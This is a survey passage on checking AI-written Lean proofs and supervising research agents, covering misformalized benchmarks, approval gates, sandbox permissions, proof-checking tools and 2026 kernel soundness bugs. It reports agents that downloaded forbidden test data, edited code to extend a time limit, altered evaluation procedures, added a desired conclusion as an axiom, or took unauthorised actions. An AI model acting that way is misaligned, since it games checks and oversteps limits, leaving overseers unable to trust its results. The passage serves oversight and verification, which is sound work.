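On miniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, all 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B were free of `sorry` and of unexpected axioms. Eleven of Kimina's used `native_decide`, a command that requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The fourth check, however, flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on the test set as mismatched. Its score compares numerical summaries of the two texts, so it cannot establish whether any single item is mismatched, but the overall rate is within 1.2 points of a rate that human experts had found. The supposed proofs released for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2,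 were the problem statements with `sorry` still in place.

The mismatches on miniF2F come largely from the benchmark itself, since provers receive its statements already formalized. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, released a corrected version after finding theorems whose Lean statements were trivial or impossible to prove.

The same thing has happened with open problems. Paul Erdős posed hundreds, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved several, but according to the mathematical physicist John Baez, the proof for problem 480 was trivial and relied on an error in the formalization. Baez had repeated a mistaken account of the achievements and published a correction.

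In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community whether Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but the proof never used it.

When a user announced Aristotle's first proof of problem 728, the website's wording of the problem was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, and the problem is now considered solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often had to choose the most sensible reading of an ambiguous problem.

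The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have sorted 291 errors that they fixed in their library.

| What went wrong | Errors fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formalizer misrepresented the source | 140 | An assumption in the text is missing from the Lean version |
| The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 | The polynomials with odd coefficients |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | A question concerns only sufficiently large numbers |
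| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
| The formalizer misplaced a symbol | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | Problem 728 |

Most of these are translation errors, which someone who has the source text and knows Lean well can find. The 39 errors that began in the source would appear even in a perfectly literal translation, and correcting them takes someone who knows what the problem was supposed to be.

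A proof can still have value when the theorem is stated with an error. An audit of 100 statements from the library found 14 that were unfaithful to the original problems. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than the original, the kind of error that could produce a false success.

A library like this also helps because its statements are written before the proofs, so nobody could have shaped them to suit a particular proof. In 2026, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both long-standing questions, using statements already in Formal Conjectures. A prover working on the Riemann hypothesis can likewise use the existing statement in Mathlib.

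### A complete proof with poor definitions

A formalization can have a faithful statement and a complete proof and still contain a lot of bad code. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by inventing a convenient definition. The agent followed a textbook proof and finished in nine active days, with about 5,000 lines of code.

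One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the result as if it were a contribution to a library. The proof's overall structure was right, but the agent had written 62 definitions of its own and only one was sound. Many were far too specific. One duplicated an existing Mathlib definition under a name that referred to three unrelated things. Another renamed the condition that a number is less than the dimension of a space, which made the code harder for Lean's automatic tactics to handle. The intermediate theorems were similarly narrow, each proving only what the next step needed.

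Claude and Codex spent the next two weeks working through the expert's list of complaints. They reorganised the files and generalised the theorems on the list, but found almost no others to improve. In the second review, the definitions were no better. Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether a task has a clear finishing point. An agent can tell when it has renamed a file, but the quality of a definition depends on how well it suits later work that nobody has written yet.

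None of this makes the theorem less true, because its statement does not depend on the agent's definitions. But the next theorem's statement might, and anyone who wants to vouch for it will then have to read those definitions too and work out what each one means. The evidence comes from a single project, and the reviewer was also an author, but other maintainers of Lean projects have similar complaints. In the course slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, Testa (2026) describes AI-written definitions and statements as generally more prone to misformalization than human ones.

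### Checking a statement

The first precaution is to use library definitions wherever they exist, because many people have read and used them, while a reviewer must check each new one. Libraries don't always have the definitions a theorem needs. Browning and colleagues rated 74 of 207 recent papers in the *Annals* at the two highest levels of difficulty, and papers at the highest level need definitions that would be major research projects to formalize.

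Anyone who adds a definition should also prove a few simple facts about it, such as that the polynomial x + 1 has odd coefficients, and test it on the empty set, zero and one. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such test statements. For a theorem with several assumptions, the most valuable test is an example that satisfies all of them.

A prover can then try to prove the negation of the statement, and to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and most of its successes, on inspection, reveal a faulty statement. A surprisingly short proof of a supposedly hard theorem may also be a sign of one. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the statement may still be faulty, or the theorem may simply be hard. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*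 (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the end of a long textbook definition. The agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on that condition, and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a failure back to the missing condition.

Translating the Lean back into ordinary language makes omissions easier to see, provided the translator has not seen the original. *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare both this back-translation and the Lean code itself with the source. Such a judge can help find problems but cannot certify that there are none. On a test of 300 statements, the automated audit in *Fyan* missed 46 that did not match their source. *M2F* (2026), a system for formalizing textbooks, uses AI reviewers only to decide what people should look at first, since the reviewers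 may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements.

Finally, an expert in the subject should sign off on the statement and on every definition it uses that is not in the library. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* for a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote 18 of the statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. If the expert does not read Lean, a Lean user should go through the statement with them clause by clause.

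In a project with many theorems, the expert also needs to know which Lean theorem is meant to match which result in the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that searches for these matches. They need checking because a project can compile even if its central theorem is weaker than the published one or still rests on a `sorry`. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project for economics and computation, shows the reviewer the paper's text, the Lean statement and a back-translation side by side. It stores the reviewer's name, the time and a digital fingerprint of the approved statement, so anyone can see whether the statement has changed since approval.

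## Stepping in while a research agent is running

Once an expert has approved a formal statement, people can leave a prover to search for a proof and its kernel to check it. An open-ended run has no such check, so people often step in before it ends, as they did in more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

People can watch the agent continuously, approve each action, approve its move from one stage to the next, or choose the hypothesis for each round of work.

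| Form of supervision | What the person does | Cost in attention | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Follows the log and interrupts when something looks wrong | Constant for the whole run | Mistakes that leave the log looking normal |
| Approval of single actions | Allows or refuses each action in advance | One interruption per action, possibly hundreds | Sensible actions that serve a poor plan |
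| Human gates between stages | Reviews a finished stage before the next begins | A few reviews that need careful reading | Mistakes that the stage's summary leaves out |
| Steering at the choice of hypothesis | Accepts, edits or replaces the next hypothesis | A few decisions that need knowledge of the field and of the results so far | Errors in how the agent carries out the test |

Different ways of overseeing an agent take very different amounts of attention. In one of Queen and colleagues' case studies, an economist used DiscoveryAgent to investigate the cost of home insurance in Florida. Over seven rounds, the agent sent 160 requests to the tools that fetched data and ran analyses. Instead of approving each request, the economist chose six hypotheses. This still took work, because the agent kept trying to establish causes in a descriptive study and the economist had to correct it between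 rounds.

Continuous monitoring is the hardest form of oversight to keep up. In a test described in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A live supervisor would have had to follow the 7,230-word log as it grew. An approval prompt is quicker to read, but it shows one action without the plan behind it. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

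### Watching a few signs instead of everything

For a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory work, such as analysing videos of fruit flies. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the results, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching continuously. The lead researcher looks at a few plots to judge quickly whether an analysis is still on track.

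In one task, the agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). The researcher first plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong in an earlier step. A second plot shows the leg's speed and the cutoff below which the leg counts as in stance. Shading marks when the fly is walking, because the labels are meaningless while it grooms. The researcher can read each plot in seconds but needs to know how flies walk to choose the right ones.

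Some errors get past such plots. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. In another task, an agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer happened to fall within the permitted margin, so the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. A table with one average per fly would probably have made the shortcut obvious.

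This laboratory tested agents on tasks with known answers, so the fieldwork does not show how often a few well-chosen plots would catch errors in new research. Passi and Singh also warn that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people relax when failures are rare.

### What human gates add

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human approval gates in social science with HLER, a system that turns a dataset into a draft paper. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes questions, criticises the study design and writes the text, while fixed programs prepare the data and calculate the statistics. A person must approve the research question, then the identification strategy (how the study will separate cause from coincidence), and finally publication. Because the person approves the question and strategy before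 seeing the final estimates, they cannot choose a design for the answer it gives.

The main experiment compared 100 HLER runs with 100 runs in which the model wrote its own data code instead of using fixed programs and moved from stage to stage without gates. Three experts looked for critical failures, such as an impossible question, an invented reference or a conclusion that the results did not support. They found critical failures in 16% of the HLER runs and 72% of the others. The gap was widest on the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 16% and 88%.

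These figures make the gates look more effective than they are, because a run counts as a success even if the person refused to approve the paper. In one run, the agent compared villagers covered by a Chinese health insurance scheme with city residents to test whether the scheme affected inflammation. The comparison assumes that the two groups followed parallel trends before the scheme began, but a statistical test showed that they did not. The agent's early drafts understated this problem, and later rounds of review made it explicit. The person at the publication gate then rejected the paper, which was useful, but the run still produced no sound result.

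The experts judged the identification strategy not credible in 35 of the 100 HLER runs, yet only 16 runs count as failures. At least 19 runs with a flawed design were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because a person refused them. For judging how often the system produces sound research, the relevant comparison is the 72% against at least 35%, which is a smaller but still substantial improvement.

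Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs on two Chinese survey datasets, 20 for each combination, to separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed programs. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for the data | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Removing only the fixed programs raised the failure rate by 25 percentage points, and removing only the gates raised it by 15. These figures come from small samples, though. The 20% and 35% in the top row are four failures and seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Refusals again count in the gates' favour. It is also unclear how the fixed programs help. In the main experiment, data processing was the main fault in only one failed run on each side, even though one side used code written by the model.

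Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the gates, so the experiment cannot show the benefit per hour of attention. They do offer a formula for dividing that attention. A researcher splits a fixed amount of effort between a gate on one stage and general oversight of the whole run, and the best share for the gate is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) · ln(χ · n · ψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here n is the number of candidate results the agent produces at that stage, and χ rises as the candidates become more alike in quality. The productivity of effort is ψ_A at the gate and ψ_Z in general oversight. If χ is 2 and both productivities are 3, the gate should get 23% of the effort when the agent produces one candidate and 77% when it produces five. When the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the stage needs no gate. The experiment did not estimate these quantities, so the formula mainly supports putting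 gates where an agent generates many alternatives that someone has to sort.

### Steering at the choice of hypothesis

Queen and colleagues compared an autonomous run of DiscoveryAgent, in which the agent chose its own hypotheses, with a steered run, in which a machine-learning scientist experienced in protein modelling chose them between rounds. The task was to predict how mutations change what a protein does, using ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory assays that measure such effects. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the mutations, with 1 being a perfect match.

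The scientist guided the agent towards modelling the effects of mutations directly, and the agent trained a model on the laboratory measurements using 98 features of each mutation. The autonomous agent instead combined the scores of existing predictors. The guided agent's model reached a median correlation of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous agent's, and did better on 134 of the 217 assays.

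A statistical test makes it unlikely that the steered model's lead across the 217 assays is luck. But the assays compare only two finished models, each from a single run, so they do not show what a second autonomous run would have produced or how another scientist would have steered. The runs also differed in the language model that wrote the code. The steered agent used Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eight rounds, while the autonomous one used the smaller Sonnet 4.6 throughout. When Queen and colleagues gave the same task to a simpler coding agent, it scored 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That gap is larger than the one between the steered and autonomous runs, though it could itself be chance.

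The choice of task also limits the inference. Agents need the least guidance on work with a numerical score, such as predicting mutations. Steering may matter more in open-ended research, but the open-ended case studies had no autonomous run for comparison, so their evidence is the scientists' own accounts. A computational biologist who studied genes in immune cells likened the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student, and found that the agent's initial hypotheses often needed substantial editing. Even with a scientist choosing the hypotheses, some errors in testing them went unnoticed at first. In one round, the agent treated genes as related copies of one another because their names began with the same letters, and only a later audit found the mistake.

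In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a 23-stage research agent on ten machine-learning topics under seven regimes, from no human input to approval at every stage. One regime had three fixed gates, and another brought the researcher in at six decisions, including the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment. Targeted input at such points led to better papers than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. Ten topics is a small sample, and the team was testing its own system, but the result is plausible because a person who must approve 23 stages has less time to think about the ones that matter.

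People can also let agents explore first and step in afterwards. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) recommends letting agents run autonomously to screen many directions cheaply, then having people steer them to turn the most promising directions into verified results.

### When the agent stops making progress

Autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent change a training script, run it, and keep the change if a score improves. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* tests what a person could add to this loop. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input is worth paying for.

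Claude Opus 4.7 ran 50 experiments over about eight hours to try to improve a small language model. The score measured how often the model agreed with a dataset of judgements about which of two answers is better, and the untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. One experiment reached 0.508, but the agent could not reproduce it, and its final version scored 0.492. After the tenth experiment, the agent noted that it should try different kinds of change, including LoRA (training a small add-on instead of the whole model), but it never tried LoRA in the remaining 40.

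A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model and asked it to review the 50 experiments and propose something new. The model suggested LoRA, together with a cleaner selection of the training data. The two resulting versions scored 0.628 and 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this and did not name a method.

Prolific had 305 people compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and collected 1,507 judgements. Two versions from the autonomous loop beat the untrained model in 52% to 53% of comparisons, which could be due to chance. The two steered versions beat it in 66% and 60%. The version that won 66% had the lower automatic score of the two, although people who compared them directly had no clear preference.

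This was one run on one task. The researcher stepped in after the loop had finished, so the test is better evidence for taking a fresh look at 50 completed experiments than for interrupting a run. The request was also so general that software could have sent it on a schedule, which Prolific suggests trying but has not tested.

Two other projects published records of what people told their agents. In *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining a language model's behaviour from its internal workings, an agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. Four only restarted it after it ran out of room for its working text, and one told it that a proposed experiment would break the rules. The most consequential input came after almost four hours, when the researchers told it to try radical approaches. It then stopped making small adjustments and came up with a new type of method by itself. The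 researchers also encouraged it to try a particular method it had already considered and put aside, but that method did not help.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that also stalled while looking for better neural-network designs. The researchers told it to prioritize structural changes over tuning settings. Later they gave it five examples of possible directions, and its next set of hypotheses included adaptations of all five. Examples can restart a stalled search but also narrow it, so a general prompt is better when a researcher wants the agent's own ideas.

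Neither project reran its agent without the prompts, so both agents might have recovered unaided. Still, the three stalls look alike, and *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: the score an agent is optimising doesn't show which direction to try next, so the loop ends up refining its current best version. A general prompt takes minutes, so it is worth sending one whenever the score has been flat for a while.

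### Decisions that need an experienced researcher

A general prompt is less likely to help when the agent has misunderstood its own evidence. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 decisions that senior researchers had corrected while agents worked on 26 projects, in fields from robotics to cell imaging. The work lasted about six months, and the researchers reviewed the projects several times a day. The table groups the corrections by the kind of judgement involved, and some belong to more than one category.

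| Judgement | Cases | What the agent did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | Started costly runs before basic checks, or ran experiments too small to answer the question |
| Focus | 122 | Tested a different claim, or improved a stand-in measure |
| Noticing anomalies | 88 | Passed over suspicious results that called for a check |
| Adapting | 65 | Kept a hypothesis or strategy after the results had shown what should change |
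| Sufficient evidence | 47 | Declared success or failure too early |
| Repetition | 4 | Repeated work whose answer it already had |

In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks. The agent claimed in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, and it proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for suitable tasks. An audit later found that the scoring program, which would also have graded the larger model, had skipped the step that extracts the answer from the model's text. Regrading the same outputs turned 70 of the 480 zeros into correct answers.

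Simple rules such as "start small" do not cover the planning cases. In one, the agent planned to begin with 200 items in each condition, when a pilot with 20 would have shown whether the setup worked. In another, it planned three short training runs that could only repeat a known failure, when it should have planned one full-length run.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether models could recognise the corrections. Each model received the project's files as they stood before the senior researcher stepped in, and chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. GPT-6 Astra chose the corrected plan 59.5% of the time, and the other four models chose it between 29% and 39% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects, and had an AI assistant to explain the files, chose it 73.4% of the time. A colleague new to a project may therefore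 be able to make many of these corrections, even without the senior researcher's experience.

The models' average rose from 39% to 56% without the project files. The files include the original agent's explanations, some of them mistaken, and models sometimes accepted these as fact. Asking the models to reconsider did not solve the problem. Across the five models, a first reconsideration corrected 422 wrong answers but introduced 302 new errors, and a second corrected 264 but introduced 305.

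Sun and colleagues kept only cases on which the models' answers varied, so the scores do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary research. The corrected plans also reflect some hindsight, because a language model wrote them from the completed project histories. In the programming example, the corrected plan repairs the scoring fault, which the senior researcher had not identified when stepping in. The scores are still useful for comparing categories, because Astra chose correctly in 72% of the anomaly cases but only 56% of the planning cases and 55% of the focus cases. A researcher with little time should spend it asking whether the next experiment is the right size and whether it answers the project's question.

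Some systems try to save the researcher's attention by letting the agent decide when to ask for help. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a mode in which the agent considers after each cycle whether to pause, for example because the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions or because further work would add little. Liu and colleagues' system pauses when its estimated uncertainty is high, and it learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it. If the researcher approves everything without reading it, the system will learn to stop asking.

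Both designs depend on the agent recognising when it is in difficulty, and the agents that Sun and colleagues studied often did not. *Position* (2026), a paper on how scientists and agents work together, gave an agent running on the small model GPT-5-mini a tool for asking the user questions and tested it on ten research tasks. It concluded that agents could get better at knowing when to ask and what to ask for. For now, it is safer to use an agent's requests for help alongside fixed gates, not in place of them.

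### Permissions for actions outside the run

A researcher can correct a poor hypothesis at the next gate, but by then it is too late to stop an irreversible action. People therefore need to decide before the run what the agent can access, and have software enforce those limits.

Telling an agent not to do something does not guarantee that it will comply. Queen and colleagues told the autonomous version of DiscoveryAgent not to download the test data for the protein task, but it did so anyway. They traced the download to a particular round, restored the files from the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses, and reran the later rounds. Kosmos also retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet when they tried it on the same task, so they left it out of the comparison. Agents also change rules inside their own workspace. According to *The Agentic Scientist*, the first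 version of The AI Scientist edited its code to extend its time limit, and the paper's own agent changed the evaluation procedure in some of its experiments.

Liu and colleagues limit what their agent can do during a run. It has network access while it installs software and fetches data, but loses it when the experiments begin. It reports its results through a program that it can read but not alter, so it cannot change how its success is measured.

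In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, some of them on systems outside the laboratory. The laboratories responded by restricting what the agents could access.

Requiring approval for individual actions makes most sense for the few that reach outside the sandbox and cannot be undone. A researcher has time to read each prompt if those are the only ones, but will soon stop reading if the agent also needs approval for every file it opens.

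For laboratory instruments, people can set most of an agent's permissions in the experimental plan. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), an agent runs a technique that measures a material's composition by knocking atoms off its surface, which destroys the measured spot. The researcher approves a plan that fixes the checkpoints and the quality criteria. At each checkpoint, the agent can accept the measurement, correct a setting, retry a limited number of times, or pause the run and call a person. Every command to the instrument, whether from the agent or the researcher, goes through the same control software. The agent can stop a run on its own only if the operator has allowed it for that run.

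## Checking a formal proof written by a machine

A theorem prover can search unattended because software can check its result afterwards. In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask of any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Answering the first requires a person who knows the subject. Software can answer most of the other three, but only if the user runs the right checks.

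The Lean Language Reference recommends four, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it establishes | What the user still has to trust | What it newly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, given everything the file imports | The imported libraries, including their axioms | Unfinished steps in this proof, and honest bugs in tactics |
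| List of axioms | The theorem depends only on the axioms listed | The honesty of the libraries' authors | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere beneath the theorem |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepts the stored proofs a second time | That the stored files are well formed, and that nobody has tampered with the computer or the statement's meaning | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator with several kernels | The submission proves the trusted statement, using only permitted axioms, according to every kernel used | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, and that the kernels do not all share a bug | Proofs written to deceive |

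### Why an AI proof counts as possibly malicious

The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its goal is a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. It calls code malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends comparator for any proof that might belong there.

This precaution does not assume that the prover intends to cheat. When a mathematician writes a faulty proof, the kernel will usually catch the mistake. But a prover may try thousands of variations and keep the one that Lean accepts, so if there is a loophole, the search may find it without anyone having planned to use it. Research agents have already taken such shortcuts, as when DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data against instructions.

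Human review lowers the risk because most known ways of getting around the kernel need unusual low-level code. A reader who finds only ordinary definitions, theorems and tactics can reasonably rely on the lighter checks. But few people will read a machine-written proof of a hundred thousand lines, so in practice most long AI proofs need the strictest check.

### Tick marks and the list of axioms

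When Lean accepts a theorem, two blue ticks appear beside it in the editor. They cover the theorem itself but not the results it uses. In this example, the second theorem gets its ticks although the first has no proof:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a * b = b * a := by
  sorry

theorem seven (x : Nat) : x * 7 = 7 * x :=
  swap x 7

#print axioms seven
-- 'seven' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

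The last command lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`, so a gap shows up in the list however deeply it is buried. An ordinary theorem should depend on at most three axioms:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one. If 1/2 and 2/4 count as equivalent, they become the same fraction.
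- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection known to be non-empty, without giving a rule for the choice. Lean uses it to derive the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Mathematicians use all three routinely, and the manual describes them as benign. If the list includes any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. When GPT-5 added its desired conclusion as an axiom in Kim and colleagues' experiments, this command would have exposed it.

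Bugs in Lean can also make its ticks misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem in Lean 4.33.1. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. The bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function for extracting part of a string, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

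### Proofs that rely on running a program

The list may also contain axioms with `_native` in their names. These indicate native evaluation, which people use when a proof requires a long calculation that the kernel could do only slowly. Lean instead compiles the calculation into an ordinary program and runs it, and the kernel accepts the answer as an axiom.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) presents a checker for safety claims about systems that change continuously over time. A theorem in Lean establishes that whenever the checker returns "true", the safety claim holds. Lean's kernel verifies this theorem once, and each check then runs as compiled code, for speed. The user therefore also has to trust Lean's compiler to translate the checker correctly.

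The manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside established tactics, such as the one that settles questions about fixed-length binary numbers. It is riskier in a prover's own code, because any disagreement between the compiled program and the kernel can allow a false proof. Libraries can replace a function with a faster version for compiled code, and the user then has to trust that the two versions agree.

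Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check calculations done by native evaluation, because they have no access to the compiler. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has made a proof's dependence on these calculations easier to see. Tactics that use native evaluation now add a separate axiom for each calculation, instead of one general axiom about trusting the compiler. For an unreviewed AI proof, it is simplest to forbid native evaluation and have the prover find another proof. If the calculation is too long for that, someone has to review the code that performs it.

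### Checking the stored proof again

Lean users can write programs that construct proofs, called metaprograms, such as tactics. A metaprogram can also use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's record without sending it through the kernel. The manual's third check, lean4checker, addresses this by running the proofs that Lean stored during the build through the kernel again. With the option `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries. It also catches some bugs in how Lean keeps track of what the kernel has accepted.

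Some services skip the step of replaying a proof through the kernel. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service that runs Lean tools, including a quick proof check that assumes every theorem went through the kernel in the normal way. The quick check accepts a test case from lean4checker's collection in which a contradiction enters the record unchecked, while a replay rejects it. *AXLE* acknowledges this, explaining that the service is meant for cooperative users, and advises anyone checking outside code to add a stricter tool. By the manual's definition, a prover's unreviewed output is outside code, even though the company running the prover may consider itself a cooperative user.

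A replay with lean4checker assumes that the stored files are correctly formatted, but a determined attacker could corrupt them. The more basic problem is that code in a Lean project can take over the computer during the build, after which no check run on that computer can be trusted.

### Comparator and the separate statement

Comparator deals with both problems by isolating the untrusted proof from the statement and the checking. Jason Rute (2025) had proposed a similar official tool on the Lean community's forum that May, for situations such as AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. Rute wanted a failure of the tool to shock people as much as a kernel bug would.

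First, someone writes a "challenge" file in a trusted environment, containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the submission inside a sandbox, so any hostile code runs there, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on, checks the axioms, and runs the chosen kernels on the exported proof.

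The challenge has to be separate because Lean is extensible. A file can introduce its own notation, and the libraries it imports can change how Lean interprets what follows, so a statement in the prover's own file may look correct but mean something else. Comparator compares the two statements as Lean interprets them, so altered notation does not help the prover.

Some problems also require an object, such as a formula for all the solutions of an equation. The challenge then leaves a definition blank as well, for the prover to fill in. A person has to read that definition, because the prover could write "the set of all solutions", which may satisfy the formal statement without identifying the solutions.

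The manual advises running comparator with its `--paranoid` option on any proof that might be malicious. This sends the proof to several independently written kernels, as people did in November with the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

*Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a smaller project, shows how such checks look in a published record. Its author reports that all 4,502 listed claims in the Lean companion use only the three standard axioms, and that the proofs of 3,653 theorems match statements restated in a separate file. A replay through the kernel covered all 141 modules of the library, but it used an earlier version than the one released. The author removed two claims and one of the compared theorems in between, which is probably harmless, but a careful user would run the replay again. These checks don't establish whether the statements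 match the book, and for that the author relied on review by AI.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

All of these checks assume that the kernel is correct. A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a false statement, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a single such bug can be enough to prove any statement.

Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but its tasks include working out the type of every expression, deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition, and handling inductive types, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the online guide quoted earlier. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members, as the natural numbers are built by starting from zero and repeatedly adding one. Several of the year's bugs were in the kernel's handling of inductive types.

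People found many of the bugs with the help of AI, including seven in Rocq. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about Lean's most embarrassing case, concedes that Isabelle, another proof assistant, has also had soundness bugs.

That case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

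Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day.

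The "disproof" relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. The official kernel omitted a check on certain inductive types. nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed in nanoda's current version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

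The table lists the main repairs to Lean during the summer.

| Release | Who found the problem | Effect on comparator and other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator could accept a false proof. lean4lean had the same bug, and the older nanoda had a different one |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named in the release notes | One further bug could affect comparator unless the user added a kernel such as nanoda |
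| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with the company's internal models | Three bugs. nanoda caught the first but shared the second, and the third affected only kernels built on Lean's own runtime |

The bug in the first row could be exploited only by a program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. The next bug was worse because it also affected people who followed the recommended procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, including both July fixes and several precautionary checks.

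OpenAI's three reports came from deliberate attempts to break the kernel with AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three needed specially constructed input, so they did not threaten people who were only checking their own code. The developers again added precautions beyond the fixes. The kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new inductive type, which it previously assumed were correct.

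### How independent the other kernels are

Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one. Two, nanoda and lean4lean, were developed independently of the official team. The other two, con-leche and con-ron, are written in Lean and Rust and are verified, meaning that each has a formal proof that it does what its specification requires. Verification is meant to prevent bugs like the one that caused the Collatz episode. De Moura describes that bug as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

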